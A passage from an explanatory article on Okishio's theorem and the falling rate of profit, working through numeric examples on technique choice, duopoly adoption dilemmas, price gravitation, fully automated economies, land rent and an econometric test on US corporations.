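The good initially costs 0.81 hours of pay. All four versions reduce operating cost, but the last two lower the general rate of profit. The results are similar when the capital-good industry innovates, with limits of 4.57 and 16.03. Lyu's table gives a general rate of 22.7 per cent at the upper limit, which is lower than the rate for a technique that needs even more equipment. This is an error, as solving the equations gives about 25.7 per cent.

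### Whether firms would use Lyu's rule

Lyu shows mathematically that the definition of cost matters, but Okishio's proof cannot show which definition is right. All capital in Okishio's model is circulating, so every pound of cost is also a pound of capital advanced for one period. Adding a 38.7 per cent return to the cost of both techniques therefore leaves the cheaper one cheaper. Okishio had no need to choose between operating and capitalised cost, because they always rank techniques the same way in his model. Accounting standards don't settle the matter either, since they govern how firms report costs, not which machines they buy.

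Take the version that needs eight times the old equipment. At the original price of 2.03, a single adopter's position changes as follows.

| | Old technique | New technique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 1.388 | 1.205 | −0.183 |
| Profit | 0.644 | 0.827 | +0.183 |
| Capital advanced | 1.664 | 3.413 | +1.749 |
| Profit margin on operating cost | 46% | 69% | |
| Rate of profit | 38.7% | 24.2% | |

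The firm invests another 1.749 and earns another 0.183, a return of 10.4 per cent. It could have earned 38.7 per cent by putting the same money into any other industry, or into more plant of the old kind. The firm is again choosing by Shaikh's criterion, accepting a lower rate of profit to get a higher margin.

The rule becomes even harder to defend once every firm has followed it. At the original prices, adopters earn less than firms elsewhere, so the industry can return to the general profit rate only if the price of its product rises. In the example, the price rises from 0.81 to 0.86 hours of pay. Shibata had likewise taken a higher price as a sign that firms would not adopt a method.

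In Marx's example of the twelve-hour day, a firm that keeps the old method makes a loss. In Lyu's example, a firm that went back to the old technique would earn 46.8 per cent on its capital while the others earned 30. It could undercut them by about 13 per cent and still earn 30 per cent. Lyu's lower rate of profit therefore lasts only if no firm in the industry, and no potential entrant, compares returns on capital.

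Shaikh could answer that the firms adopting the new technique would win a price war. At the new equilibrium prices, their operating cost is 1.30, compared with 1.51 for the firm still using the old technique, so they could drive that firm out by selling at just under 1.51. But if other prices and wages stayed the same, the adopters would earn only about 6 per cent at that price, and capital would leave for industries that earn 30 per cent.

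The rule also gives strange results for very durable equipment. As δ approaches zero, the limit on adoption becomes infinite, and Lyu accepts that firms would then always want a machine that saves labour. A firm following the rule would buy a million-pound machine that never wore out even if it saved only one hour of work a year.

A sensible firm would still make the investment in the table if, for example, it expected the price of its product to fall by at least 23 per cent, from 2.03 to 1.56 or below, while its costs stayed the same. At 1.56 both techniques earn 10.4 per cent, and at any lower price the new one earns more.

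Cheap credit is another possible reason, but only if the firm cannot sell more at the current price. If it can borrow at 5 per cent, the extra capital costs 0.087 in interest and brings in 0.183, so its profit after interest rises. But the same loan would bring in 0.68 if the firm used it to expand production with the old technique. In Okishio's economy, each firm is small enough to sell as much as it likes at the current price. A firm with a large share of its market cannot, and its decisions also affect the price its rivals receive.

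### A prisoner's dilemma between two firms

Baldani and Michl (2000), in *Technical Change and Profits*, analyse markets with only a few firms. A new technique lowers the cost of each extra unit but raises fixed costs, which a firm pays however much it produces. Each firm has a reason to adopt the technique and produce more, but when they all do, the price falls. Baldani and Michl find conditions under which every firm then earns less profit than before. Michl reports that this happens for a wide range of values in their model.

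In one example, two firms, A and B, sell the same article. Its price in pounds is 100 minus the total number they sell, and each firm chooses the output that gives it the most profit given the other's output. Each firm has £2,000 of capital. An article costs £40 to make with the old technique and £28 with a new machine. The machine costs £500 and lasts two years, so wear adds £250 a year to costs.

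| | B keeps the old technique | B buys the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old technique | A earns £400 (20.0%), B earns £400 (20.0%) | A earns £256 (12.8%), B earns £534 (21.4%) |
| A buys the machine | A earns £534 (21.4%), B earns £256 (12.8%) | A earns £326 (13.0%), B earns £326 (13.0%) |

If neither firm buys the machine, each sells 20 articles at £60. If only A buys it, A sells 28, B sells 16 and the price falls to £56. If both buy it, each sells 24 at £52. Each firm makes a larger profit and a higher rate of profit by buying the machine, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and their rate of profit falls from 20 to 13 per cent.

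This result can occur even when both firms consider the return on capital. The £500 machine adds £134 a year to A's profit if B has not bought one, a return of 27 per cent, and £70 if B has, a return of 14 per cent. A therefore does better by buying in both cases, as long as it could earn no more than 14 per cent elsewhere. The firms start out earning 20 per cent, so a barrier such as patents or the cost of building up a brand must keep outsiders from entering their market.

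The outcome depends on how much the machine adds to a firm's yearly fixed costs. If it adds less than £176, both firms gain from adopting it. Between £176 and £320, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm's best choice leaves both worse off. Between £320 and £384, only one firm will buy it, and above £384 neither will.

Here competition forces a firm to act against its own longer-term interest, as Shaikh describes. In the model, a firm with a large market share gains sales from its rival by adopting first and loses sales if it waits, which gives it the reason to adopt that was missing from the factory example.

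This does not imply that the general rate of profit falls, because the model covers only one market. Customers in that market pay £52 instead of £60. On this demand curve, they gain £352 a year, while the two firms together lose £148. If the customers are other firms, the cheaper input raises their profits, and the average rate across the economy may rise. If they are workers whose money wages stay the same, their real wage rises, and Okishio's theorem already allows the rate of profit to fall in that case.

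Kang and Rieu (2009), in *The Case for Reformulating Marx's Theory of the Falling Rate of Profit*, apply the same idea to the whole history of an economy. They call early accumulation an Invisible Hand game, in which firms that pursue their own profit also raise everyone else's. Later it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. According to Michl, this happens when output per unit of capital starts to fall faster than, roughly, the profit share rises. If the profit share grows by 2 per cent a period and output per unit of capital falls by 1 per cent, the rate of profit rises by about 1 per cent of its level. If the profit share's growth then slows to half a per cent, the rate of profit falls by about half a per cent each period.

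Firms in this second model face the same coordination problem as in Michl's one-good example, so the result again depends on rising wages. In an exchange with Laibman, Frank Thompson drew the stricter conclusion that technical change of this kind can by itself only raise the rate of profit, and that the rate falls when accumulation pushes up wages. In *Accumulation, Technical Change, and Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Laibman (1998) replied that the pressure of accumulation on wages produces cycles in the rate of profit but no trend.

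Even when no firm has market power, changes in prices and wages can cause a sensible choice of technique to lower the rate of profit. Yoshihara and Veneziani (2023), in *The general equilibrium effects of localised technological progress*, study an economy with many small firms and only circulating capital, where the wage depends on how much capital there is for the available workers. Suppose an innovation is profitable at the old prices but leaves more capital than those workers can use. Firms then compete for workers, wages rise and the rate of profit falls to zero. They also prove that if the economy reaches a new equilibrium using the innovation and wages have not risen, the rate of profit tends to rise, as Okishio said.

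## Whether competition reaches the new equilibrium

Okishio's theorem compares the general rate of profit before a new technique is adopted with the rate after competition has equalised returns again. Economists call this comparative statics, which compares two equilibria without tracing the path between them. If the economy never reaches the second equilibrium, the rate that the theorem predicts never becomes the general rate of profit.

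Okishio's theorem assumes that competition establishes a new equilibrium after firms adopt a new method, and he came to see this as a serious limitation. In *Competition and Production Prices*, Okishio (2001) wrote that the theorem "has no realistic meaning" if competition does not do this, though he did not retract the proof. He added that Marx firmly believed that it did. The question had interested Okishio for forty years. *Marx on competition* (Nikaido 1983) lists two papers that Okishio published in Japanese in 1961, the year of the theorem, on whether natural prices and a uniform rate of profit are stable.

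### Competition without technical change

Okishio's 2001 paper examines what competition does when techniques stay the same. For suitable parameters and initial conditions, all rates of profit converge to zero. Okishio called this Schumpeter's result because the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, unlike Ricardo and Marx, thought that competition eliminates profit unless innovation keeps creating it.

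With techniques fixed, the general rate of profit depends only on the real wage, so it can settle at zero only if wages rise until they absorb all the output left after replacing materials. Accumulation can raise wages that far if neither the workforce nor output per worker grows, because owners reinvest their profits and use more and more capital to compete for the same workers.

A one-good economy can illustrate this. Suppose growing a unit of corn takes half a unit of seed and an hour of labour, and workers can supply 100 hours a year. The harvest is always 100 units, and firms spend 50 on seed and the rest of their capital on wages. They reinvest half their profit.

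| Year | Capital advanced | Hourly wage | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.300 | 20 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.400 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 95 | 0.450 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 97.5 | 0.475 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| Limit | 100 | 0.500 | 0 | 0% |

Okishio tentatively concluded that continuous innovation, a growing labour supply or independent consumption by capitalists can prevent this outcome. In the corn economy, if owners ate 10 units a year whatever their profit, capital would stop growing at 90 and the rate of profit would stay at 11.1 per cent. If they kept reinvesting half their profit while the workforce or output per hour grew by 2 per cent a year, the rate would settle at 4 per cent.

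In the two-industry example, profit under the original technique disappears when the hourly wage rises from 0.4 to 0.667 units of the wage good. Each unit contains 1.5 hours of labour, so at that wage workers receive the whole product of their labour. Hagiwara, in *均等利潤率と実質賃金率* (The Uniform Rate of Profit and the Real Wage Rate), likewise identifies labour productivity as the wage's upper limit.

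None of this contradicts the theorem, because the technique stays constant while the real wage changes. But it also does little to support Marx's argument. He attributed the falling profit rate to innovation, while here profit vanishes because firms have stopped innovating.

Yoshihara and Veneziani (2026), in *Where do Competitive Prices Go?*, reach a similar result in a neoclassical model where people live forever and plan their work, consumption and saving. With a given technology, prices converge to what Marx called prices of production, at which every industry earns the same rate of profit. If people care as much about the future as the present, prices converge to labour values and profit vanishes.

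If people instead require 5 per cent more goods next year in return for giving some up today, the model implies a long-run rate of profit of about 5 per cent, whatever the technique. Wages would then absorb the gains from a better technique. But every market in the model clears in every period, so the result leaves open whether prices would settle if firms were stuck with goods they could not sell.

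### A stable and an unstable case

Salvadori and Signorino point out in *The Classical Notion of Competition Revisited* that the classical economists had no formal proof that market prices gravitate towards prices that equalise profit rates. Economists have looked for one since the mid-1970s, with mixed results.

*Gravitation of market prices towards normal prices* (Bellino and Serrano 2017) compares two kinds of model. In both, capital moves to the industry with the higher rate of profit, which then produces more. The models differ in how prices respond to a shortage. In the older "cross-dual" models, the price keeps rising for as long as the shortage lasts. In Bellino and Serrano's version, which follows Adam Smith, how far the price is above its normal level depends on the size of the shortage, so the price falls as the shortage shrinks.

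In the two-industry example, if owners consume all their profit, the economy needs 50 machines for every 100 units of the wage good under the original technique and 62.5 under the new one. Machines are therefore scarce just after every machine maker has switched. They still sell at the old price of 1.481 instead of the new normal price of 1.380.

The table shows the results of both rules from this point, with the real wage fixed and capital equally responsive to profit differences. A shortage of 12.5 machines keeps the price 0.101 above normal under Smith's rule, but raises it by 0.101 each period under a simplified cross-dual rule.

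| Period | Machines per 100 units of wage good, Smith's rule | Price of a machine, Smith's rule | Machines per 100 units of wage good, cross-dual rule | Price of a machine, cross-dual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 1.481 | 50.0 | 1.481 |
| 1 | 56.5 | 1.428 | 56.5 | 1.581 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 1.400 | 71.6 | 1.630 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 1.387 | 96.0 | 1.556 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 1.383 | 119.0 | 1.285 |
| 5 | 62.4 | 1.381 | 105.2 | 0.829 |

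Under Smith's rule the economy moves smoothly to the equilibrium in Okishio's theorem. The average rate of profit jumps from 29.8 to 32.4 per cent as soon as machine makers adopt the technique, then climbs towards 34.2.

Under the cross-dual rule, the price of machines is still far above normal when the shortage ends. Machine makers therefore still earn more than wage-good makers, so capital keeps flowing into machine making and the shortage turns into a glut. The price then falls for as long as the glut lasts, and ends up below normal. Bellino and Serrano report that the swings in the pure cross-dual model grow no matter how weakly prices and capital react.

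Smith's rule can also be unstable if reactions are too strong. In this example, the swings would grow if capital responded a little more than three times as strongly. The rule also assumes much of what it is supposed to explain, because it defines the market price as the normal price plus or minus a gap that disappears once output is right. Bellino and Serrano defend this as a faithful account of what Smith meant. It may be, but it doesn't explain how a market finds the normal price.

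Other changes can stabilise the cross-dual model. Duménil and Lévy calculate each industry's profit from the goods it actually sells, so a glut reduces producers' profits before the price falls. In Rotta's *Effective Demand and Prices of Production* (2021), whether profit rates equalise similarly depends on whether firms find buyers. In a model by Seoane Salazar (2026), market prices keep fluctuating around prices of production without converging on them or diverging.

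Ian Steedman pointed out in 1984 that, with three or more goods, an industry whose price is above normal can still earn less than the average rate of profit if the prices of its inputs are even further above normal. Capital would then leave an industry that ought to expand. Pierangelo Garegnani answered that this can happen in particular industries, but that with a given technique and real wage, industries cannot all earn more than the normal rate of profit, or all earn less, at the same time.

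### When the next technique arrives too early

Firms innovate again before prices settle. The case for temporal valuation rests on the falling prices this can cause. But innovating before prices settle also creates a problem for the theorem even when inputs and outputs are valued at the same prices. Okishio's proof assumes that every industry earns the same rate of profit at the prices firms use to compare techniques. If profit rates differ between industries, firms may adopt a technique that lowers the eventual general rate.

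Suppose all machine makers use the new technique, but a glut has pushed the price of a machine down to 1.25. Wage-good makers, who use a quarter of a machine and an hour of labour per unit, discover a method that needs half a machine and 12 minutes of labour.

| | Machine price of 1.25 (glut) | Machine price of 1.380 (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the wage good, old method | 0.7125 | 0.745 |
| Cost of the wage good, new method | 0.705 | 0.770 |

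The method is viable during the glut but would not be at normal prices. If every wage-good maker adopts it and prices then settle, the general rate of profit is 33.4 per cent. With the same real wage, it would have been 34.2 per cent if they had kept the old method, so mechanisation has lowered the rate of profit.

The fall is small, though, and firms have a reason to reverse it, because once prices have settled, a wage-good maker that went back to the old method would earn 36.1 per cent. The lower rate lasts only if switching back is expensive, for instance because the firm has already paid for the equipment, or if another disturbance comes first. The example shows how a run of innovations can produce mistakes, but it does not establish a steady downward trend in the profit rate.

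*An equation for a time-dependent profit rate* (2017) goes further, arguing that economies have not usually been in equilibrium and that the equilibrium rate is essentially the maximum possible, so disturbances lower profits more than they raise them. It relies on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which implies that at any prices at least one industry earns no more than the equilibrium rate. But the theorem also implies that at least one industry earns no less, so the average can be above or below that rate. With machines priced at 1.30 and output in its normal proportions, the two industries in the example earn 32.7 and 37.9 per cent, and the average is 35.5, above the equilibrium rate of 34.2.

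How much these disturbances matter depends on how quickly prices adjust. *The 3 Dynamics of the 3rd Volume of Marx's Capital* distinguishes the short-term business cycle, the long-term formation of prices of production, and historical tendencies such as the falling rate of profit. Comparing equilibria is a good approximation if prices of production form much faster than techniques change, but a poor one if major innovations arrive every few years in industries that take a decade to adjust.

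### Skott's model of imperfect competition

Even if the economy settles, it may not settle at the equilibrium Okishio described. *Imperfect Competition and the Theory of the Falling Rate of Profit* (Skott 1992) models an economy in which firms maximise profit and can hire as many workers as they want at a given money wage, so workers put no pressure on wages. The rate of profit still falls if the economy starts with a low organic composition of capital, but it eventually approaches a long-run level. Skott therefore offers the model as a possible explanation for part of the decline in profitability during early industrialisation, not for a permanent decline.

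Skott drops the premise of perfect competition, in which no firm is large enough to influence prices. The example of two rival firms buying a machine also assumed imperfect competition, but only in a single market. In Skott's model, profits can fall as a whole economy develops.

The model also fixes the money wage, whereas the theorem fixes the real wage. The two assumptions differ when mechanisation makes consumer goods cheaper, because the same money wage then buys more. If the wage good in the two-industry example became more than about 10 per cent cheaper with the money wage unchanged, the general rate of profit would end up below its original level. In *利潤率の長期低落傾向と置塩定理の展開（上）*, a Japanese review of the debate, Itaki (2004) similarly proposes replacing the constant real wage with a money wage that cannot fall, and argues that the rate of profit can then decline.

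A low rate of profit in such a model is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but it is a problem for applying the theorem to actual economies, where employers and workers agree on wages in money terms and many firms can influence their prices.

### What technique alone does to the rate

A defender of Okishio can accept all of this and still make a narrower claim. At any real wage where a technique in a basic industry cuts costs at equilibrium prices, adopting it raises the general rate of profit compatible with that wage. Rising wages, a shortage of buyers or prices that fail to settle may lower the actual rate by more than the technique raises it.

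This holds even where competition has already eliminated profit. In the two-industry example, the profit rate under the original technique is zero at a wage of 0.667. If machine makers then adopt the new technique, which cuts their unit cost by 15 per cent at those prices, the general profit rate rises to 8.2 per cent at the same wage. Further accumulation could bring the rate back to zero, but only after the wage rises to 0.762.

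## Profit in an economy without workers

If firms go on mechanising until machines do all the work, Marx's theory and Okishio's equations give opposite predictions about profit. In Marx's theory, an economy without workers produces no surplus value, so there should be no profit. In Okishio's equations, eliminating labour removes a cost, which should leave more profit. Two writers argued over this case in the journal New Left Review in 1984 and 1985, when industrial robots were spreading quickly through Japanese factories.

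### Software as the last source of surplus value

The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel argued in *Late Capitalism* in the early 1970s that full automation was the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism. In his view, an automated firm could still make a profit by absorbing surplus value that workers produced elsewhere. But as automation spread, there would be less surplus value to absorb, so capitalism could never automate all of industry and agriculture.

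Morris-Suzuki (1984), in *Robots and Capitalism*, accepted this limit for the economy as a whole but not for manufacturing. Japan had about 3,000 robots in 1978 and over 19,000 in 1982, yet its companies' rate of profit stayed between 5 and 6 per cent. Morris-Suzuki conceded that this automation might be too recent or too small to test Mandel's theory, but offered another explanation. After a skilled spray painter guides a robot's arm through a job once, the robot can repeat it endlessly. The painter's knowledge has become software, which the firm owns. Living labour moves from making goods to writing and improving this kind of software, and so does the creation of surplus value.

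Software, however, doesn't wear out. The labour used to make it is spread over more and more products, so the value of each product falls and the firm's profit dwindles unless it keeps a monopoly. Firms therefore have to keep replacing their software and products, in what Morris-Suzuki calls a perpetual innovation economy. Mandel had already objected that capitalism could not turn all workers into scientists without undermining its hierarchy, which depends on keeping manual and intellectual work apart. Morris-Suzuki answers that firms instead break up research and programming into routine tasks. But firms can then start to automate innovation too, so this answer postpones Mandel's limit without removing it.

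### Steedman's fully automated economy

In *Robots and Capitalism*, a reply under the same title, Steedman (1985) rejected the premise that Mandel and Morris-Suzuki shared. He argued that private owners can earn a positive, uniform rate of profit in an economy with no workers and no surplus value. If so, full automation would show the limit of the labour theory of value rather than of capitalism.

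His example has three industries, and only software makers employ anyone.

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Consumption good | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each period the three industries use up 5 units of software and 8 of hardware, make the same amounts again and have one unit of the consumption good left over. Firms pay wages at the end of the period, so wages are not part of the capital they advance. If s and h are the prices of software and hardware, w is the wage and the consumption good costs 1, then

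5s = (1 + r)(s + h) + wL

8h = (1 + r)(3s + 5h)

1 = (1 + r)(s + 2h)

Steedman solved these equations for L = 1, with a wage of half a unit of the consumption good, and for L = 0. The table adds two cases in between and a last column with profit and capital valued by the labour they contain.

| Labour | Surplus value, in units of labour | Profit, in units of the consumption good | Rate of profit | Rate of profit in labour time |
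|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 29.6% | 21.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 31.7% | 0 ÷ 0 |

Profit is what remains of the one unit after wages. With no workers to pay, owners receive the whole unit, a return of 31.7 per cent on their software and hardware. They would earn the same if people still did the work without pay, so full automation here raises the actual rate of profit to the maximum rate.

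The last column supports only part of Mandel's argument. Surplus value shrinks to nothing, as he said, but software and hardware also contain less and less labour, so the rate of profit measured in labour time rises towards 23 per cent instead of falling. This rate has no meaning once all the labour has gone.

Firms in the example use up their software every period, but Morris-Suzuki's argument relied on software that lasts for ever. Durable software that anyone could copy free would raise the general rate of profit further. Hardware makers would use 5 units of hardware to make 8, a profit rate of 60 per cent. A firm that wrote software would earn nothing from it without a copyright or some other monopoly, as Morris-Suzuki thought, but the firms that used it would earn more.

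Morris-Suzuki (1986) returned to automation in *Capitalism in the Computer Age* and began with its practical effects. Managers had automated to cut labour costs and gain more control over their workers. In doing so, they had helped cause structural unemployment, stagnant demand and trade friction, which they had mostly neither foreseen nor wanted. These effects can hurt profits even if Steedman is right that profit doesn't require surplus value.

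### Machines that make machines

In an 1898 essay on Ricardo, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev described an economy run entirely by machines and concluded that its owners could still make a profit. According to the HET Website, he now counts as the first "Neo-Ricardian". Gehrke and Kurz (2006) note in *Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz* that Bortkiewicz praised Dmitriev for explaining profit from the technical conditions of production, which include the goods that workers need.

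The two-industry example shows what happens to Okishio's theorem in this case. Suppose a firm finds a way to make a machine from a number a of machines and no labour, while a unit of the wage good still takes a quarter of a machine and an hour of work. At the original prices, the new method is cheaper only if a is below 0.770, the ratio of a machine's cost to its price. Once every machine maker has adopted it, the price of a machine cancels out:

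p = (1 + r)ap, so r = 1/a − 1

If a were exactly 0.770, r would stay at 29.8 per cent. Any labour-free method that firms want to adopt therefore raises the general rate of profit. If a is 0.7, for example, the rate rises to 42.9 per cent.

The wage does not appear in this formula. Under the original technique, raising the hourly wage from 0.4 to 0.5 units of the wage good would have cut the general rate of profit from 29.8 to 17.2 per cent. When machines are made without labour, the same increase only makes them cheaper relative to the wage good.

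| Hourly wage | Price of a machine | General rate of profit | Wage goods that one period's profit on 100 machines buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 42.9% | 51.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 42.9% | 34.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 42.9% | 17.1 |

Owners still lose when wages rise, because their profits buy fewer wage goods, but the rate of profit doesn't change. Machine makers no longer need the wage good, even indirectly, so the wage-good industry is no longer basic and, like a luxury industry, doesn't affect the general rate of profit. The wage has an upper limit of 0.7, at which machines would be worth nothing.

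A labour-free method also puts a floor under the rate of profit. If a is 0.8, the method would yield a profit rate of 25 per cent, and no firm would choose it at the original prices. But if rising wages pushed the general rate below 25 per cent, the method would become viable and stop the fall. The argument that profit rates fall because wages rise with productivity therefore fails below this floor, provided that making machines takes no labour at all.

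The rate of profit also has an upper limit, which Gehrke and Kurz trace in Sraffa's notes on Bortkiewicz. Bortkiewicz had followed each good back through its inputs to a first stage where people worked without equipment. If such a stage existed, the rate of profit could rise without limit as wages fell to zero. Sraffa replied that people always make goods with the help of other goods, so the maximum rate is finite. He remarked that it takes some abstraction to treat a calf as the product of human labour and leave out the cow and the bull. In labour-free machine making, the actual rate of profit equals the maximum rate, 1/a − 1.

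### Growth without a labour shortage

John von Neumann's model, which Roemer used for durable machines, describes an idealised economy. Cockshott and Renaud (2016) explain in *Humans robots values* that this economy makes goods in the same proportions as it uses them, and that its growth rate equals its rate of profit. The model treats labour as another product, made from the food and clothes that workers need, so robots can replace it without changing the mathematics. Von Neumann also studied what a machine would need to build copies of itself.

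If a is 0.7, 100 machines produce about 143 in a period. If owners reinvest everything, the stock of machines grows by 42.9 per cent each period, the same as the rate of profit. Cockshott and Renaud call this the reductio ad absurdum of capitalism, in which firms staffed by robots trade with one another and make only machinery and more robots. If owners instead spent the whole surplus on luxuries, as in Steedman's example, the economy would not grow.

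Cockshott and Renaud add that the usual prediction, that robots will lower the return on capital, assumes every industry still needs people. Okishio's result that profit disappears when production techniques stay the same also assumes this, because it depends on a shortage of workers. Robots that can make more robots remove this shortage.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, work out exactly when this happens in a neoclassical model. Robots can do any job, and firms make robots using other machinery and the work of people or robots. The crucial requirement is that making one robot would take the work of less than one robot if the other machinery were almost free. They call this self-replication, and it corresponds to a being below 1.

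In the main example, a robot does the work of ν people, and making one requires the work of at least 1/(2ν) robots. If ν is a half or less, robots never become cheap enough to use, because making them requires people, whose wages rise as capital accumulates. Labour's share of national income then stays at half. If ν is above a half, there is an upper limit on the price of robots and a lower limit on the return on capital. When ν is 1, that lower limit is 41 per cent a period before depreciation.

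If enough households save, the economy then grows without limit and labour's share of income approaches zero. Even so, Ray and Mookherjee find that wages can rise without limit if people in some occupations remain productive enough compared with robots.

### What Marxists can reply

Supporters of temporal valuation can still reach Mandel's conclusion, because they value machines at what firms paid for them. Suppose an economy has 100 machines worth 500 hours of labour and then stops employing anyone. If a is 0.7, it has 143 machines a period later, but they are still worth 500 hours in total because no new labour has been added. Each machine is therefore worth 30 per cent less, and profit in labour time is zero. Money profit, however, is zero only if money prices also fall by 30 per cent.

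Another reply is that an economy without workers would no longer be capitalist. Heteconomist's *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* argues from Marx's theory that people might still work, but they would no longer sell their capacity to work, and their activity would not create value. Morris-Suzuki also treats wage labour as part of what makes an economy capitalist. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it gives owners no reason to stop automating, since the owners in Steedman's example earn 31.7 per cent whatever the system is called.

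Ramin Ramtin, whose work Harman (1991) discusses, expected automation to leave a vast number of people unemployable and a smaller number employed mainly to stop them rebelling. He thought this would worsen capitalism's problems. Unrest on that scale could threaten profits whether or not the labour theory of value is correct.

The economist Branko Milanovic applied Marx's formula to AI in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*. Jacobin published a version in July 2026 as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that if automated firms made up the whole economy, there would be almost no surplus value and the rate of profit would approach zero. But AI may also increase demand for work that people do better, such as nursing, coaching and fine cooking. Competition equalises rates of profit, so automated firms would receive much of the surplus value from this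 labour-intensive sector.

Suppose automated firms advance 700 in capital and employ nobody. Labour-intensive firms advance 50 for equipment and 250 for wages, and their workers produce 250 of surplus value. The average rate of profit is 25 per cent, so automated firms receive 175 of the 250. Milanovic thinks the average may even rise as AI spreads. In Marx's terms, the average can rise only if surplus value grows faster than capital, and a workforce of fixed size cannot sustain that if the value of capital keeps growing.

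The two-industry example has the same division, because only the wage-good makers employ workers. If the hourly wage rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the rate of exploitation in their industry falls from 150 to 67 per cent, yet the general rate of profit stays at 42.9 per cent. Machine makers' profits therefore can't depend on surplus value from the wage-good industry. The labour-intensive sector matters more for wages than for the rate of profit, but it may not be enough to maintain labour's share of income. Ray and Mookherjee show that even if workers can keep moving into jobs that suit people better than robots, labour's share shrinks unless richer households spend a large enough part of their income on such work.

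Milanovic also asks who would buy the output, which is a question about demand. He makes his point about value in an earlier thought experiment, quoted by CESRAN, about a factory with thousands of robots and one worker. The robots last a year, so replacing them is very expensive, and he concludes that net income would be low because one worker creates little new value. But the machines in the labour-free example also last only one period, and after using 100 of the 143 new machines as replacements, the owners still have 43 left.

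### Land, energy and rent

These examples leave out land, energy and minerals, and an economy without a labour shortage would soon need more of them. At 42.9 per cent a period, the stock of machines would grow a hundredfold in 13 periods. Cockshott and Renaud expect such growth to continue until it reaches the physical limits of the Earth.

Ricardo's theory of rent explains what would happen to profits on the way to an economy without workers. ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* cites his warning that ground rent absorbs more and more of the surplus as capital accumulates. When farmers have to use poorer land, the price of grain must cover their higher costs there. Farmers then compete for the better land until its rent cancels out its cost advantage.

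Machine makers would face the same problem if they needed sites with cheap power and good ore. Suppose making a machine takes 0.7 of a machine on the best sites, and 0.8, 0.9 and 1 on progressively worse sites. The worst sites in use determine the general rate of profit.

| Machines needed to make one on the worst sites in use | General rate of profit | Profit per machine made on the best sites | Rent per machine made on the best sites |
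|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.9% | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 25.0% | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 0.078 | 0.222 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 0.300 |

Profit and rent here are measured in machines. The best sites always yield a surplus of 0.3 machines, but landowners take a growing share of it and eventually all of it.

In the labour-free example, the rate of profit would not fall if food prices and wages rose, which was Ricardo's explanation for falling profits. Scarce farmland would make food more expensive relative to machines, but the general rate would stay at 42.9 per cent because machine makers need neither workers nor food. Only a shortage of something they use, such as energy or ore, can lower it.

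When sites are scarce, a cost-cutting technique can lower the general rate of profit even if no wages are paid. Suppose there are 120 of the best sites and firms make 100 machines a period. Making each one takes one site and 0.7 of a machine. Twenty sites are empty, so rent is zero and the rate of profit is 42.9 per cent. A firm then discovers a method that needs only 0.65 of a machine but two sites. While empty sites remain, it pays no rent and earns 53.8 per cent.

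The other firms want to copy it, but making all 100 machines this way would take 200 sites. Rent rises until both methods are equally profitable, which happens when it reaches about 0.067 of a machine per site. Firms then make 20 machines by the new method and 80 by the old one.

| | Before the new method | After it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Machines advanced as capital | 70 | 69 |
| Surplus | 30 | 31 |
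| Rent | 0 | 8 |
| Profit | 30 | 23 |
| General rate of profit | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The innovation adds one machine to the surplus, but landowners receive eight. No single firm can reverse this by giving up the new method, because one firm is too small to affect rents. The next-best sites stay empty because a firm there would earn only 25 per cent.

This doesn't contradict Okishio's proof, which assumes that industry produces every input except labour. But it shows that mechanisation can lower the general rate of profit even if wages don't rise, prices don't fall and the firms that adopt it make no mistake. Firms that already own their sites would collect the rent themselves, so the loss falls on those that lease. Once sites are scarce, though, a method that needs fewer of them reduces rents and raises the rate of profit. Whether rent absorbs the gains from automation therefore depends on whether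 innovation saves land, energy and minerals faster than growth uses them up.

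## What profit data and AI investment show

All the evidence on mechanisation and profit comes from economies where firms still hire people. Statistics can help show whether the premises of Okishio's theorem are close enough to reality for mechanisation to raise the rate of profit when real wages stay the same. They can't overturn the proof, which is mathematical.

### A test on American companies

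In the conference paper *The Empirical Relevance of the Okishio Theorem*, Li, Gu and Liang tested the theorem on US nonfinancial corporations from 1947 to 2018. They believe theirs is the first econometric test. Earlier studies were descriptive. Tazoe, for instance, estimated an equilibrium rate of profit from Japanese data and found that it rose, but did not examine whether new techniques had raised it.

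Li and colleagues measured the rate of profit as after-tax profit divided by net worth (what companies own minus what they owe). They measured the organic composition of capital as equipment and buildings per unit of labour at constant prices, and this ratio almost tripled over the period. They controlled for the real wage, the rate of investment, the frequency of mergers, the price of equipment relative to labour, and the price of US exports relative to imports.

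Their regression relates each year's rate of profit to the previous year's rate, and to the current and previous values of everything else. The results are elasticities, which give the percentage change in the rate of profit when the organic composition rises by 1 per cent. In the main version, the rate of profit is 1.81 per cent lower in the same year, so a rate of 5 per cent would drop to 4.91. A year later there is a positive effect of 2.54 per cent, and 58 per cent of any change in profitability carries over from one year to the next. The long-run effect is therefore

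(−1.81 + 2.54) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 1.75

and the 5 per cent rate would end up at about 5.09. Li and colleagues also tried a different measure of technique and a different measure of profitability.

| Capital in the rate of profit | Measure of technique | Effect in the same year | Years until the total effect is positive | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth | Fixed assets per unit of labour | −1.81 | 2 | 1.75 |
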